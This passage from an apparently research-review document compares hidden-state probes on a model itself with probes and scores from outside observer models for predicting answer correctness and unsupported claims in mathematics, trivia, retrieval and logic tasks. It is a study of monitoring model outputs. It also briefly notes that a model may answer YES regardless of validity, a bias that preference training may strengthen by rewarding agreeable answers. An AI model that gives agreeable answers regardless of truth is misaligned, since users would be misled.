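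A probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an AUC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME, with calibration errors of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.10. A probe on an ordinary Llama model of the same size did much worse on MATH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens a model's ability to verify its own answers. But reasoning models also write out more of their checking, which outside observers can read.

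On MATH, the probe became more accurate as the model approached its next answer. Accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a passage, 69 per cent halfway, 74 per cent just before the end and 79 per cent at the end. The absolute figures mean little, because about 77 per cent of the intermediate answers were correct, so calling them all correct would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. But the rise suggests that some of the information about correctness appears only as the model works. It doesn't show how early the first answer's correctness can be predicted, because the model gave six or seven intermediate answers per problem, so most passages began after it had already stated one.

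Zhang and colleagues' result favours one part of the timing explanation, that more information becomes available during the solution. Because they used only the target model's own hidden states, their result doesn't show whether outside observers could also get that information.

### Outside readers of an unfinished solution

Some experiments have given outside observers the same partial solutions, but most of these observers were weak readers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used the first step of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's solution to predict whether the model would solve a MATH problem. A probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a TF-IDF classifier that read the text. They call the difference a "concealment gap", but TF-IDF only weighs words and can't check whether a step is valid, so the text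 may still contain the information it missed.

BERT had a similar problem in the experiments by Afzal and colleagues. It became less accurate on all three of Llama's problem sets when given the whole solution. The extra text can't have removed information about the answer, so BERT must have failed to use that information.

In the logic task of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning outperformed a word-based classifier. DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same visible text, about matched the probe, with an AUC of 0.770 compared with 0.758. DeBERTa's result was fragile, falling to 0.523 when the label came from the first answer in each reply instead of the last.

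For a second set of questions, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so a predictor can't succeed by recognising hard questions. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, DeBERTa in 72 per cent and the word-based classifier in 75 per cent. Incorrect answers tended to be the ones that the model would state sooner, and all three predictors seem to have detected early signs of this. The reasoning did contain information beyond the question's difficulty, but outside observers could read that information too.

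In the same comparison on grade-school mathematics, the probe ranked 53 per cent of 253 pairs correctly after 96 tokens, which is compatible with chance. Yuan and colleagues found somewhat higher error scores for wrong solutions than for right ones to the same MATH problem, but they had only 13 to 24 suitable problems per model. When they used the probe to choose among twelve solutions by the 3-billion-parameter model, it picked a correct one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for random choice and 75 per cent for taking the most common answer.

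Hidden states also don't seem to show clearly when a solution goes wrong. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe that had an AUC of 0.81 at the end of a solution, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. Of the larger model's solutions that had become unrecoverable partway through, the probe still gave 81 per cent at least an even chance of success. A probe trained differently ranked these failures lower, so the first probe's training may explain part of its weakness.

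Once the solution is finished, the target's hidden states don't appear to have a decisive advantage over the text either. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a small network on these hidden states to pick the best of eight solutions. It usually beat a 55-million-parameter model that read the text, but a 7-billion-parameter text model trained for mathematics did better than the small network on the three harder benchmarks. These models differ too much in size and training to show whether the hidden states or the text contain more information.

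None of these experiments tests the timing explanation directly by training a probe on a comparable observer's hidden states as it reads the target's partial mathematical solution. Researchers could cut each solution at several points, give the same text to both models, and compare the probes on right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The self-probe should predict correctness better than the observer's probe after the first few steps if a private signal develops during the work, but about equally well if the text is enough to predict success throughout. The evidence from weaker readers leans towards the second outcome, mainly because the best of them already predict correctness nearly as well as the self-probes.

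### Limits of the mathematics test

Lack of data could explain almost any result on GSM1K, but it can't easily explain the result on MATH, where the disagreement subsets were much larger.

An unusually good observer is also unlikely to explain the MATH results. If one model represented mathematical problems so well that it hid the other models' private signals, it should have had a clear lead when it was the target. None of the four targets had one when the results were averaged over layers. Choosing the best of several observers lowers the gap slightly, which may be why the gaps on MATH were just below zero, but the factual gaps were mostly positive even though they were calculated the same way.

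The models might also share so much of their processing that little about success in mathematics is specific to any one of them. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for shared information about correctness in models from eight families, using 800 questions, 200 each from GSM8K, a science exam, a test of common misconceptions and a test of everyday reasoning. They trained a probe to predict one model's correctness from its hidden states, then used the same probe to predict a second model's correctness from that model's hidden states.

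The transferred probes were 66 per cent accurate on average, compared with 62.9 per cent for always predicting the more common outcome and 55 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels. The gain of about three percentage points over predicting the more common outcome appeared in 78 of 91 pairs of models. But models do better on some of the four tests than on others, so a probe could gain that much by recognising which test a question came from. The average also mixes mathematics with other subjects, and each model's predictions used its own hidden states. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an observer could replace a target in mathematics.

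Usama and Chang then removed the part of the hidden state that best predicted correctness, and only 1.5 per cent of the models' answers changed. They had restricted this test to the five problems that all 14 models in their main group solved, so there were at most 70 answers, and 1.5 per cent is about one. On the 224 problems that at least ten models solved, 5.5 per cent of answers changed. The shared signal seems to have little effect on answers, but it could still be a useful predictor, and it could be either public or private.

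Usama and Chang compared models' hidden states using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same set of questions. Across all subjects, models were more alike on questions that most of them failed (0.897) than on questions that most of them solved (0.830). On GSM8K's mathematics problems, they were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, though they acknowledge that they formed this explanation after seeing the result.

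If they are right, that would support the idea that success in mathematics depends on skills that observers can recognise. It would also suggest looking for private signals on the hard problems, where the models differ most. But the similarity score is a poor guide to what models have learned, because untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on it, while trained models scored 0.612.

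## Observer models that read the finished answer

An observer that reads only the question can estimate how likely the target is to answer it correctly. Once the target has answered, the observer can also compare the answer with its own knowledge.

Suppose an observer model answers 60 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly and leaves the rest unanswered, and that which questions it answers is independent of which ones the target gets right. It scores the target's answer 1 if it matches its own, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if it has no answer of its own. A correct answer then scores higher than an incorrect one unless the observer has no answer to either question, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of pairs. Those pairs are ties and count as half, so the AUC is 0.84 + 0.08 = 0.92. The observer uses no information about the target's hidden states or past record.

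Question-only tests leave out this information, so their AUCs understate how well an observer can judge a finished answer. Real observer models do worse than the one in the example because they tend to lack the same facts and make the same mistakes as the model they are judging.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use an observer's knowledge without training a probe. A second model reads the question and the target's answer, and they measure how much the answer surprises it:

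surprise = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T)

where p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the second model gives to the answer's T tokens. In their example, Llama 3 8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B gives the token "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, the surprise of the second model had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the target's uncertainty about its own tokens. It made no clear difference how much more accurate the second model was than the target, so an observer of similar ability can be useful if it makes different mistakes.

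### Checking a response against its sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model writes a response based on relevant passages that a system has found, but it may add claims the passages don't support. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested whether an observer's hidden states reveal such claims. They used RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses by six models in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. A response counted as unsupported if it contained any marked words. They trained their probes on 15,090 responses and tested them on 2,700 others, of which 34.9 per cent were unsupported.

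The observer reads the passages, the question and the response in one pass and generates no text. The researchers take its hidden states from a layer near the middle of the network, keep those at the T tokens of the response, and average them:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

They leave out the hidden states at the passages because all responses to the same passages share them. The states at the response still contain information about the passages through attention. They then put the numbers in h on a common scale and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training responses vary most. They keep 512 of these components and use them in a logistic regression to predict whether the response contains anything unsupported.

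Averaging helps because an invented detail can appear anywhere in a response. In a preliminary comparison on 5,000 training responses, probes on the average had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.80, while probes on the second-last token had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.70. Keeping only 512 components stops the probe from memorising its training data. Without this step, the probe on the largest observer had an AUC of 0.9995 on the training data but only 0.80 on the test data. A stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better than keeping 512 components, so 512 has no special importance.

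The final probes had AUCs of 0.879 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.888 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 for Qwen2.5-14B, so a much larger observer improved the AUC only slightly. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found the same with seven observers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, whose best AUCs on RAGTruth ranged from 0.814 to 0.837. Their classifiers used summaries of the observer's activity, such as how much each part of the network attended to the source, and a score from a separate model that checks whether one text supports another.

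Singh, Paudel and Roy described a probe on an observer, a model that had not written the response, several months before Rathmayr and colleagues, who knew of no earlier example. *A Single Direction of Truth* also describes a linear probe on an observer, tested on Google's Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion parameters. It reports that changing the model's activations along the probe's direction changed how often the model wrote unsupported text.

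### How much of the score reflects support

The headline AUCs overstate how well these probes check support. RAGTruth includes three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and describing structured data in prose. The share of unsupported responses ranged from 17.8 per cent for one task to 64.3 per cent for another, so a rule that used only the task would have had an AUC of about 0.73 on the test set. The share also ranged from 9.3 to 55.8 per cent across the models that wrote the responses, so a rule that used only the model's identity would have had an AUC of about 0.72.

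The probe on Qwen2.5-14B had an average AUC of 0.859 within a single task and 0.857 within a single writer. These are better estimates than the overall AUC of 0.894, but each controls for only the task or only the writer. Response length is a smaller concern. Length alone had an AUC of 0.664, but when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the probe's AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

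*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that a spurious correlation in the RAGTruth dataset accounted for much of the success of leading hallucination detectors. After controlling for it, those detectors did no better than supervised linear probes. All the methods tested performed close to chance on unfamiliar data.

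### Asking the same observer directly

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used its probability of answering "Yes" as the score. The AUCs were between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 lower than those of the probes on the same observers. Because both methods need only one pass through the model, Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains information that is missing from the observer's yes-or-no answer.

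The size of the gap is uncertain because Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt and did not adapt it to each model. Llama 3.1 8B's AUC of 0.418 is worse than chance, which suggests that the prompt didn't suit it, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never answered "Yes". They therefore treat these AUCs as a lower bound on what direct questions could achieve. The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on 15,090 labelled responses, whereas the observer had no examples.

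### Text by other models

The table shows how well the probe on Qwen2.5-14B judged each model's responses. There were 450 test responses per model.

| Model that wrote the response | Unsupported responses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |

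The AUC was lowest for GPT-4, possibly because stronger models make subtler errors, but the estimate is imprecise because only 42 of GPT-4's responses were unsupported. Singh, Paudel and Roy found GPT-4's responses the easiest to judge, with an AUC of 0.849 for each of their two best observers, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In both cases, an open model detected many of the unsupported responses from GPT-4, whose hidden states outsiders can't read.

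The probes were trained and tested on responses from the same six models, so Rathmayr and colleagues retrained them with one model's responses left out at a time. Because RAGTruth has a response from each model to every set of passages, in one version of the test they also removed the other models' responses to the passages used for evaluation. On average, leaving a model out changed the AUC by between −0.003 and +0.004, and they estimate that the true reduction in AUC is at most about 0.02. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on one model's style. However, all six models date from 2023, and three are different sizes of Llama 2, so the training data usually still included responses from a model closely related to the one left out.

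The probes transferred less well to new datasets than to text from new writers. On HaluEval, another collection of supported and unsupported text, probes trained only on RAGTruth had AUCs of 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain all of the decline. Even the good result on question answering may not carry over to ordinary use. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic because its creators generated the errors deliberately, and warn that detectors may respond to traces of that process. In Singh, Paudel and Roy's experiments, classifiers trained on HaluEval scored almost perfectly on it, which suggests that its errors are easy to recognise.

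### Support by the passages is not truth

RAGTruth's labels indicate whether the supplied passages support a response, not whether the response is true. If a passage wrongly dates the American premiere of *Sunset Boulevard* to 1994, a response that repeats the date is supported even though it is false, while one that gives the right date from the model's memory is unsupported.

An observer needs no knowledge of musicals to predict these labels because all the evidence is in the text it reads. This is about the most favourable case for an outsider, and success here doesn't imply that the observer can judge trivia answers written from memory. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on question-answering data without passages, labelled by whether the answers were correct. Those probes had AUCs of only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth. They differed from the main probes in other ways, including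 the observer's numerical precision, but the gap suggests that predicting the two kinds of label requires partly different signals.

The experiment can't provide a premium gap either, because Rathmayr and colleagues didn't train self-probes on the models that wrote the responses, and couldn't have for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The closest comparison is with ReDeEP, an earlier method that uses the activations of the model that wrote the response. It had an AUC of 0.824 on text by Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.916 for the observer probe. But ReDeEP's score isn't learned from RAGTruth's annotations, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model's own hidden states contain less information than an observer's.

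### Invented names and dates in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used labels closer to factual correctness. They had five models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, history and law. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web to check the names, dates, numbers and citations in each answer, which they call entities. Claude labelled an entity as hallucinated if it found the entity false or couldn't find enough evidence for it.

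The labels contained errors. A human checker agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50. In texts where the researchers had planted 904 mistakes, Claude caught 80.6 per cent of them but also flagged 15.8 per cent of the correct entities. A probe that predicted the truth perfectly would therefore appear to make mistakes when scored against these labels.

The probe gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity, and the entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. This suits phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. Training combines two losses, which measure how far the predictions are from the labels:

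loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × entity loss

The token loss scores every token separately, while the entity loss uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mostly from the highest-scoring ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also fine-tuned the model with LoRA reached 0.90.

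Obeso and colleagues also asked two Llama models whether particular sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination. The AUCs were only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning on this task barely raised them. Lack of training therefore can't explain the whole gap here, which makes it more plausible that hidden states contain information missing from a model's verdict.

### When a probe judges another model's text

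Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own text, then tested the probes as outside observers by having each model read the other four models' text. AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model reading its own text.

Probes on larger models did better on every model's text. Obeso and colleagues caution that LoRA adds more trainable parameters to a larger model, so the improvement may not come entirely from the larger model having learned more. All the probes also did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models write correct facts that smaller observers haven't learned and so can't confirm.

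The loss of 0.02 to 0.04 is not a premium gap, because each observer's probe was trained on the observer's own text, whereas an external probe is trained on labels for the target's text. Some of the loss could therefore come from unfamiliar text instead of missing private information. This effect is probably small, since the AUC changed by no more than 0.02 when Obeso and colleagues trained the probe on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model with text by Llama 3.1 8B, but the loss it might explain is also small.

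If probes on larger models did better on every model's text, at least one of them must have beaten a small model's self-probe, so the best probe for a small model's text is not the one on the small model itself. The self-probe on the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, would be expected to do best even without private information, because that model was also the most knowledgeable.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*. They split long answers into single claims, such as "George Washington was the first president of the United States", and used web or Wikipedia searches to label each claim true or false. An observer model read one claim at a time, and a probe predicted the label from the observer's hidden states. They trained the probes on claims about a range of subjects and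 tested them on claims from biographies.

| Model read by the probe | AUC, that model's own claims | AUC, Llama 3.1 405B's claims | AUC, GPT-4o-mini's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.700 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.767 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.708 |

Probes on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models did slightly better on the 405-billion-parameter model's claims than a probe on that model itself. The differences are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the largest model was better at judging its own claims. Larger observers did better on GPT-4o-mini's claims, as Obeso and colleagues also found, but even the largest reached only 0.708.

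This tie doesn't contradict the small private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions. Han and colleagues' self-probe uses the target's hidden states as the target reads a claim that another model has extracted and reworded, not the hidden states that produced the answer. The target is therefore in much the same position as any other reader, and its hidden states may no longer show whether it retrieved the fact or guessed it.

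### Finished solutions in mathematics

Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on mathematics, but only on each model's own solutions. Although the probes had learned to detect invented names and dates, their AUCs on 500 MATH problems were 0.845 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.864 for Llama 3.3 70B. With LoRA, the AUCs were 0.885 and 0.875. Each solution's score was that of its highest-scoring token. Longer solutions are more likely to include a high-scoring token, and models often write more on problems they get wrong, so length may account for part of the result.

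Gorbett and Jana tested mathematics, which neither Rathmayr and colleagues nor Han and colleagues did. They used the observer's output probabilities instead of its hidden states, scoring each solution by how improbable its tokens were, on average, under the observer model. In the four pairs of models they highlight for GSM8K, this score predicted the target's mistakes with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.70. Qwen2.5-7B could solve 90 per cent of the problems itself, yet its AUC as an observer of a small Llama model's solutions was only 0.652. Because the score averages over every token, one wrong step has little effect on it in a long solution. Later steps may not raise the score either if they follow correctly from the mistake.

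Gorbett and Jana's results show a contrast between facts and mathematics similar to the one in question-only tests. For each model, they measured how improbable the answer's tokens were and how uncertain the model's predictions were at those positions. On GSM8K, the observer's better measure beat the target's in all four highlighted pairs. On TriviaQA, the target's was better in four of eight. This similarity is weak evidence, because most of the observers were larger than their targets and the highlighted pairs are only a selection.

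A finished solution should help an observer more than the problem alone, because checking steps is often easier than finding them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They consistently agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right. This comparison overstates how easy checking is, because a model that got a third of its steps right could agree with the annotators on two thirds by rejecting every step.

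None of these experiments compares a self-probe with an external probe on complete mathematical solutions. Better results from an observer that reads the solution would show that mistakes can be detected from the text, but the target's hidden states could still contain additional information.

### A substitute model provides a different signal

Belikova and Rykov warn that an observer model's signal is not equivalent to the target model's. They class hidden-state probes as transferable to a separate model, but say that measures of the target's uncertainty are not, because they need the target's own probabilities. For example, Gorbett and Jana's measure can be calculated for a closed model's answer, but it gives the observer's uncertainty about the answer instead of the target's.

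A self-probe and an observer can disagree even when both are working properly. If the target guesses *Sunset Boulevard* and happens to be right, a self-probe might detect the guess and give the answer a low score, while an observer that has learned the fact would give it a high score. The observer's score better predicts whether this answer is correct, but the self-probe's score may better predict how the target will do on similar questions.

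An observer may give a correct answer a low score when the target knows an obscure fact that the observer doesn't. This should happen more often as the target's knowledge grows relative to the observer's. Letting the observer read the source passages, as Rathmayr and colleagues do, reduces the problem because the observer no longer has to know the fact already.

A question-only probe may become outdated when an update fixes one of the target model's weaknesses, whereas an observer that checks the answer itself can detect the improvement. But a probe that uses an observer depends on that observer staying the same. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, the AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, although the responses had not changed.

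## What answer text and output probabilities already reveal

An outsider can examine the target model's answer text, its token probabilities, and the answers it gives when asked again, without using another model. A probe on the target's hidden states is useful to a monitor only if it adds information beyond these. Two papers suggest that it adds a great deal, because models encode correct answers internally that they do not output.

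### Correct answers that models don't give

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer freely, then probed the hidden states at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They compared these probes with scores based on the models' output. Some scores summarised the values the model gave to its tokens, and others were versions of P(True), in which the model checks its own answer. One of the datasets, WinoBias, tests whether a model works out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes.

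| Model and questions | Best output score | Probe, end of question | Probe, at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Llama, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The probe at the answer had a higher AUC than every output score, by 0.04 to 0.33. But Orgad and colleagues found that probes rarely did better than the best output score on datasets the probes weren't trained on. So most of the signal that transfers between tasks seems to be available without hidden states.

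They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on all three datasets, and by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question on which the model showed no preference for the right answer. Those gains are so large partly because of how the researchers sorted the questions. One group consisted of questions where the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples. Choosing the most common answer always fails on these questions, so no other method can do worse.

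Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition. For one question, they scored many candidate answers and counted how often a correct one outranked an incorrect one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

One study defines a model as having hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states gives a higher average K than any score computed from its token probabilities. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the true answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

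The probe had the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of P(True), which was always the best external score. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts.

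K compares answers to the same question, so the probe can't succeed by recognising easy subjects. This makes the result stronger evidence than most probing results, but the probe can still succeed by recognising features of the answers. Gekhman and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The candidates were "Volvo", "Volvo Buses", three answers naming BMW, and "Stellantis". Gemma's probe ranked all eight pairs of correct and incorrect answers correctly, while P(True) ranked five correctly and the answer's probability three. But all eight can also be ranked correctly without any knowledge of buses, by placing answers that share a word with the question above those that don't.

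That rule would often work for manufacturers, and for spouses who share a surname, but seldom for authors or record labels, where the probe also did better. Conventional wording is a subtler cue that could affect all four types. The probe's training examples paired the model's most probable answer, when correct, with a wrong answer sampled at high temperature, which makes unusual wording more likely. The probe may therefore have learned partly to prefer conventional wording. A text classifier trained on the same pairs would show how much this matters, whereas the external scores in the comparison had no training.

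### A correct verdict on the wrong side of a threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) investigated where a correct verdict gets lost between a model's hidden states and its answer. They gave models a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The models had to answer YES or NO, so an observer could learn nothing from the length or style of the answer.

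The premises came from 600 short arguments, built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with an altered one, giving 1,200 trials, half of them valid. In 527 cases the alteration reversed a statement, for example by inserting "not". In 46 it replaced one person or thing with another from the premises. In the other 27 it swapped parts of a two-part conclusion, so that "the printer is on and the scanner is off" might become "the scanner is on and the printer is off".

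Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent and its answers contained no information about validity. However, a probe on its hidden states separated valid from altered conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a structure.

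Output probabilities provide a measurement between these two extremes. The logit margin is the score the model gives to YES minus the score it gives to NO:

m = u · h

where h is the hidden state after the last layer and u is the difference between the model's output weights for the two words. The margin is in effect a linear probe whose weights come with the model. If the model must choose one of the two words, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, the margin alone had an AUC of 0.887, so most of what the probe detected was already in the output scores.

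Margins can rank conclusions well even when the model's answers are no better than chance. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 4.3, 3.8 and 3.1, and three altered ones have margins of 3.4, 2.6 and 2.2. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. But all six margins are above zero, so the model answers YES to everything and is right half the time. If it answered YES only when the margin exceeded 2.93, it would get five of the six right.

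Villuri and colleagues made the same correction on the real data by fitting a single threshold on 29 structures and applying it to the thirtieth. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, and it raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, although it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4 per cent. They moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero but barely changed its AUC.

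The version of Qwen3-0.6B that was not trained on human preferences was already biased towards YES, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. Such training can reward agreeable answers, so it may still contribute to the bias. The wording of the prompt also affects the bias, so a threshold fitted to one phrasing gave only 63 to 83 per cent accuracy on others. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

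Adjusting the threshold can't fix every failure. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, so moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50 per cent. An outsider with a few labelled examples could still notice the reversal and flip the scores, which would raise the AUC to 0.97.

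### Larger models and the remaining gap

The table compares three Qwen3 models on the 1,200 trials. "Free answer" lets the model write anything, while "forced choice" takes whichever of YES or NO scores higher.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
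| AUC, logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's advantage shrinks from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grow, though even the smallest difference is statistically significant. Villuri and colleagues describe the rise from 84.8 to 94.2 per cent at 8 billion parameters as another successful repair. But forced choice without a fitted threshold already gives 94.3 per cent, so the threshold contributes nothing to the rise. The free answers did worse mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

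For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe was right on 63 per cent of the 82 trials that the model got wrong, or about 52 trials. But the probe made about 60 errors overall, for an accuracy of 95.0 per cent, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right. The net gain in accuracy from reading the hidden states was less than two percentage points.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their evidence supports this for their own task, but a badly placed threshold can't explain the earlier results. Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues both found that probes ranked answers better than P(True) did. Moving a threshold wouldn't remove that difference, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged and so changes neither AUC nor K. The threshold result is instead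 a reason not to infer from a model's wrong answers that its output lacks usable information.

### Logic, plausibility and a maze

The probe's success on the logic task came partly from cues in the conclusion alone. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that nobody could tell whether the conclusion followed, a probe on the small model's hidden states still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. For conclusions altered by negation, the AUC without premises was 0.933. A sentence with an added "not" often looks implausible by itself, which any competent reader could notice.

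When an alteration swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words, the AUC without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe that had the premises reached 0.915. The model had therefore also computed something about the argument. But the overall figure of 0.964 combines this with plausibility, and how much each contributes depends on how many alterations were negations.

A second task made false answers as plausible as true ones. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the candidate answer states where it finishes. Every false position was the true endpoint of another route with the same number of moves, and a probe given only the candidate answer did no better than chance (AUC 0.500).

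Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES on every trial. For routes of four to six moves, neither the margin (AUC 0.538) nor the probe (0.581) was very informative. For routes of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, and this difference of 0.118 is the largest in the paper. Output scores therefore captured nearly all of the probe's above-chance signal when the model was good at the task, but less than half of it when the model could only partly do the task.

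Even this larger gap doesn't imply that the information is private. The prompt contains both the route and the proposed endpoint, so anyone can check the endpoint by adding up the moves.

### The figure of 0.990 for Phi-3.5

Villuri and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.990 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on the logic task. Their wording suggests that they trained a probe on Qwen3-0.6B and applied it to Phi's hidden states, and they infer that the two models perform the same computation. But the probe can't be applied directly, because Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states contain 1,024 numbers and Phi-3.5-mini's contain 3,072. The transfer would require a mapping between the two, and the paper doesn't describe one.

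The researchers most likely trained a new probe on Phi's own hidden states, using the same trials. If so, the result shows that Phi represents validity well, but not that the two models represent it in the same way.

The result would then bear on a different question, whether another model can predict the small model's correctness. Qwen3-0.6B always answers YES, so it is right exactly when the conclusion is valid. Anything that predicts validity therefore also predicts its correctness, and a probe on Phi's hidden states is in effect an external probe. The premium gap would be 0.964 − 0.990 = −0.026. Comparing with Qwen3-4B instead avoids the uncertainty about Phi and gives nearly the same result. A probe on Qwen3-4B has an AUC of 0.989 on these trials, and its logit margin alone has an AUC of 0.979.

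The observers are more than six times the target's size, so this isn't a fair test for private information. The result does show that information missing from a model's answers can still be public, because a more capable model can work out from the prompt most of what a probe recovers from the small model.

### When the answer's appearance gives it away

Villuri and colleagues chose the yes-or-no format after testing probes on conclusions that models wrote themselves. A comparison with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness, cast doubt on the probes' apparent ability to predict which conclusions were correct.

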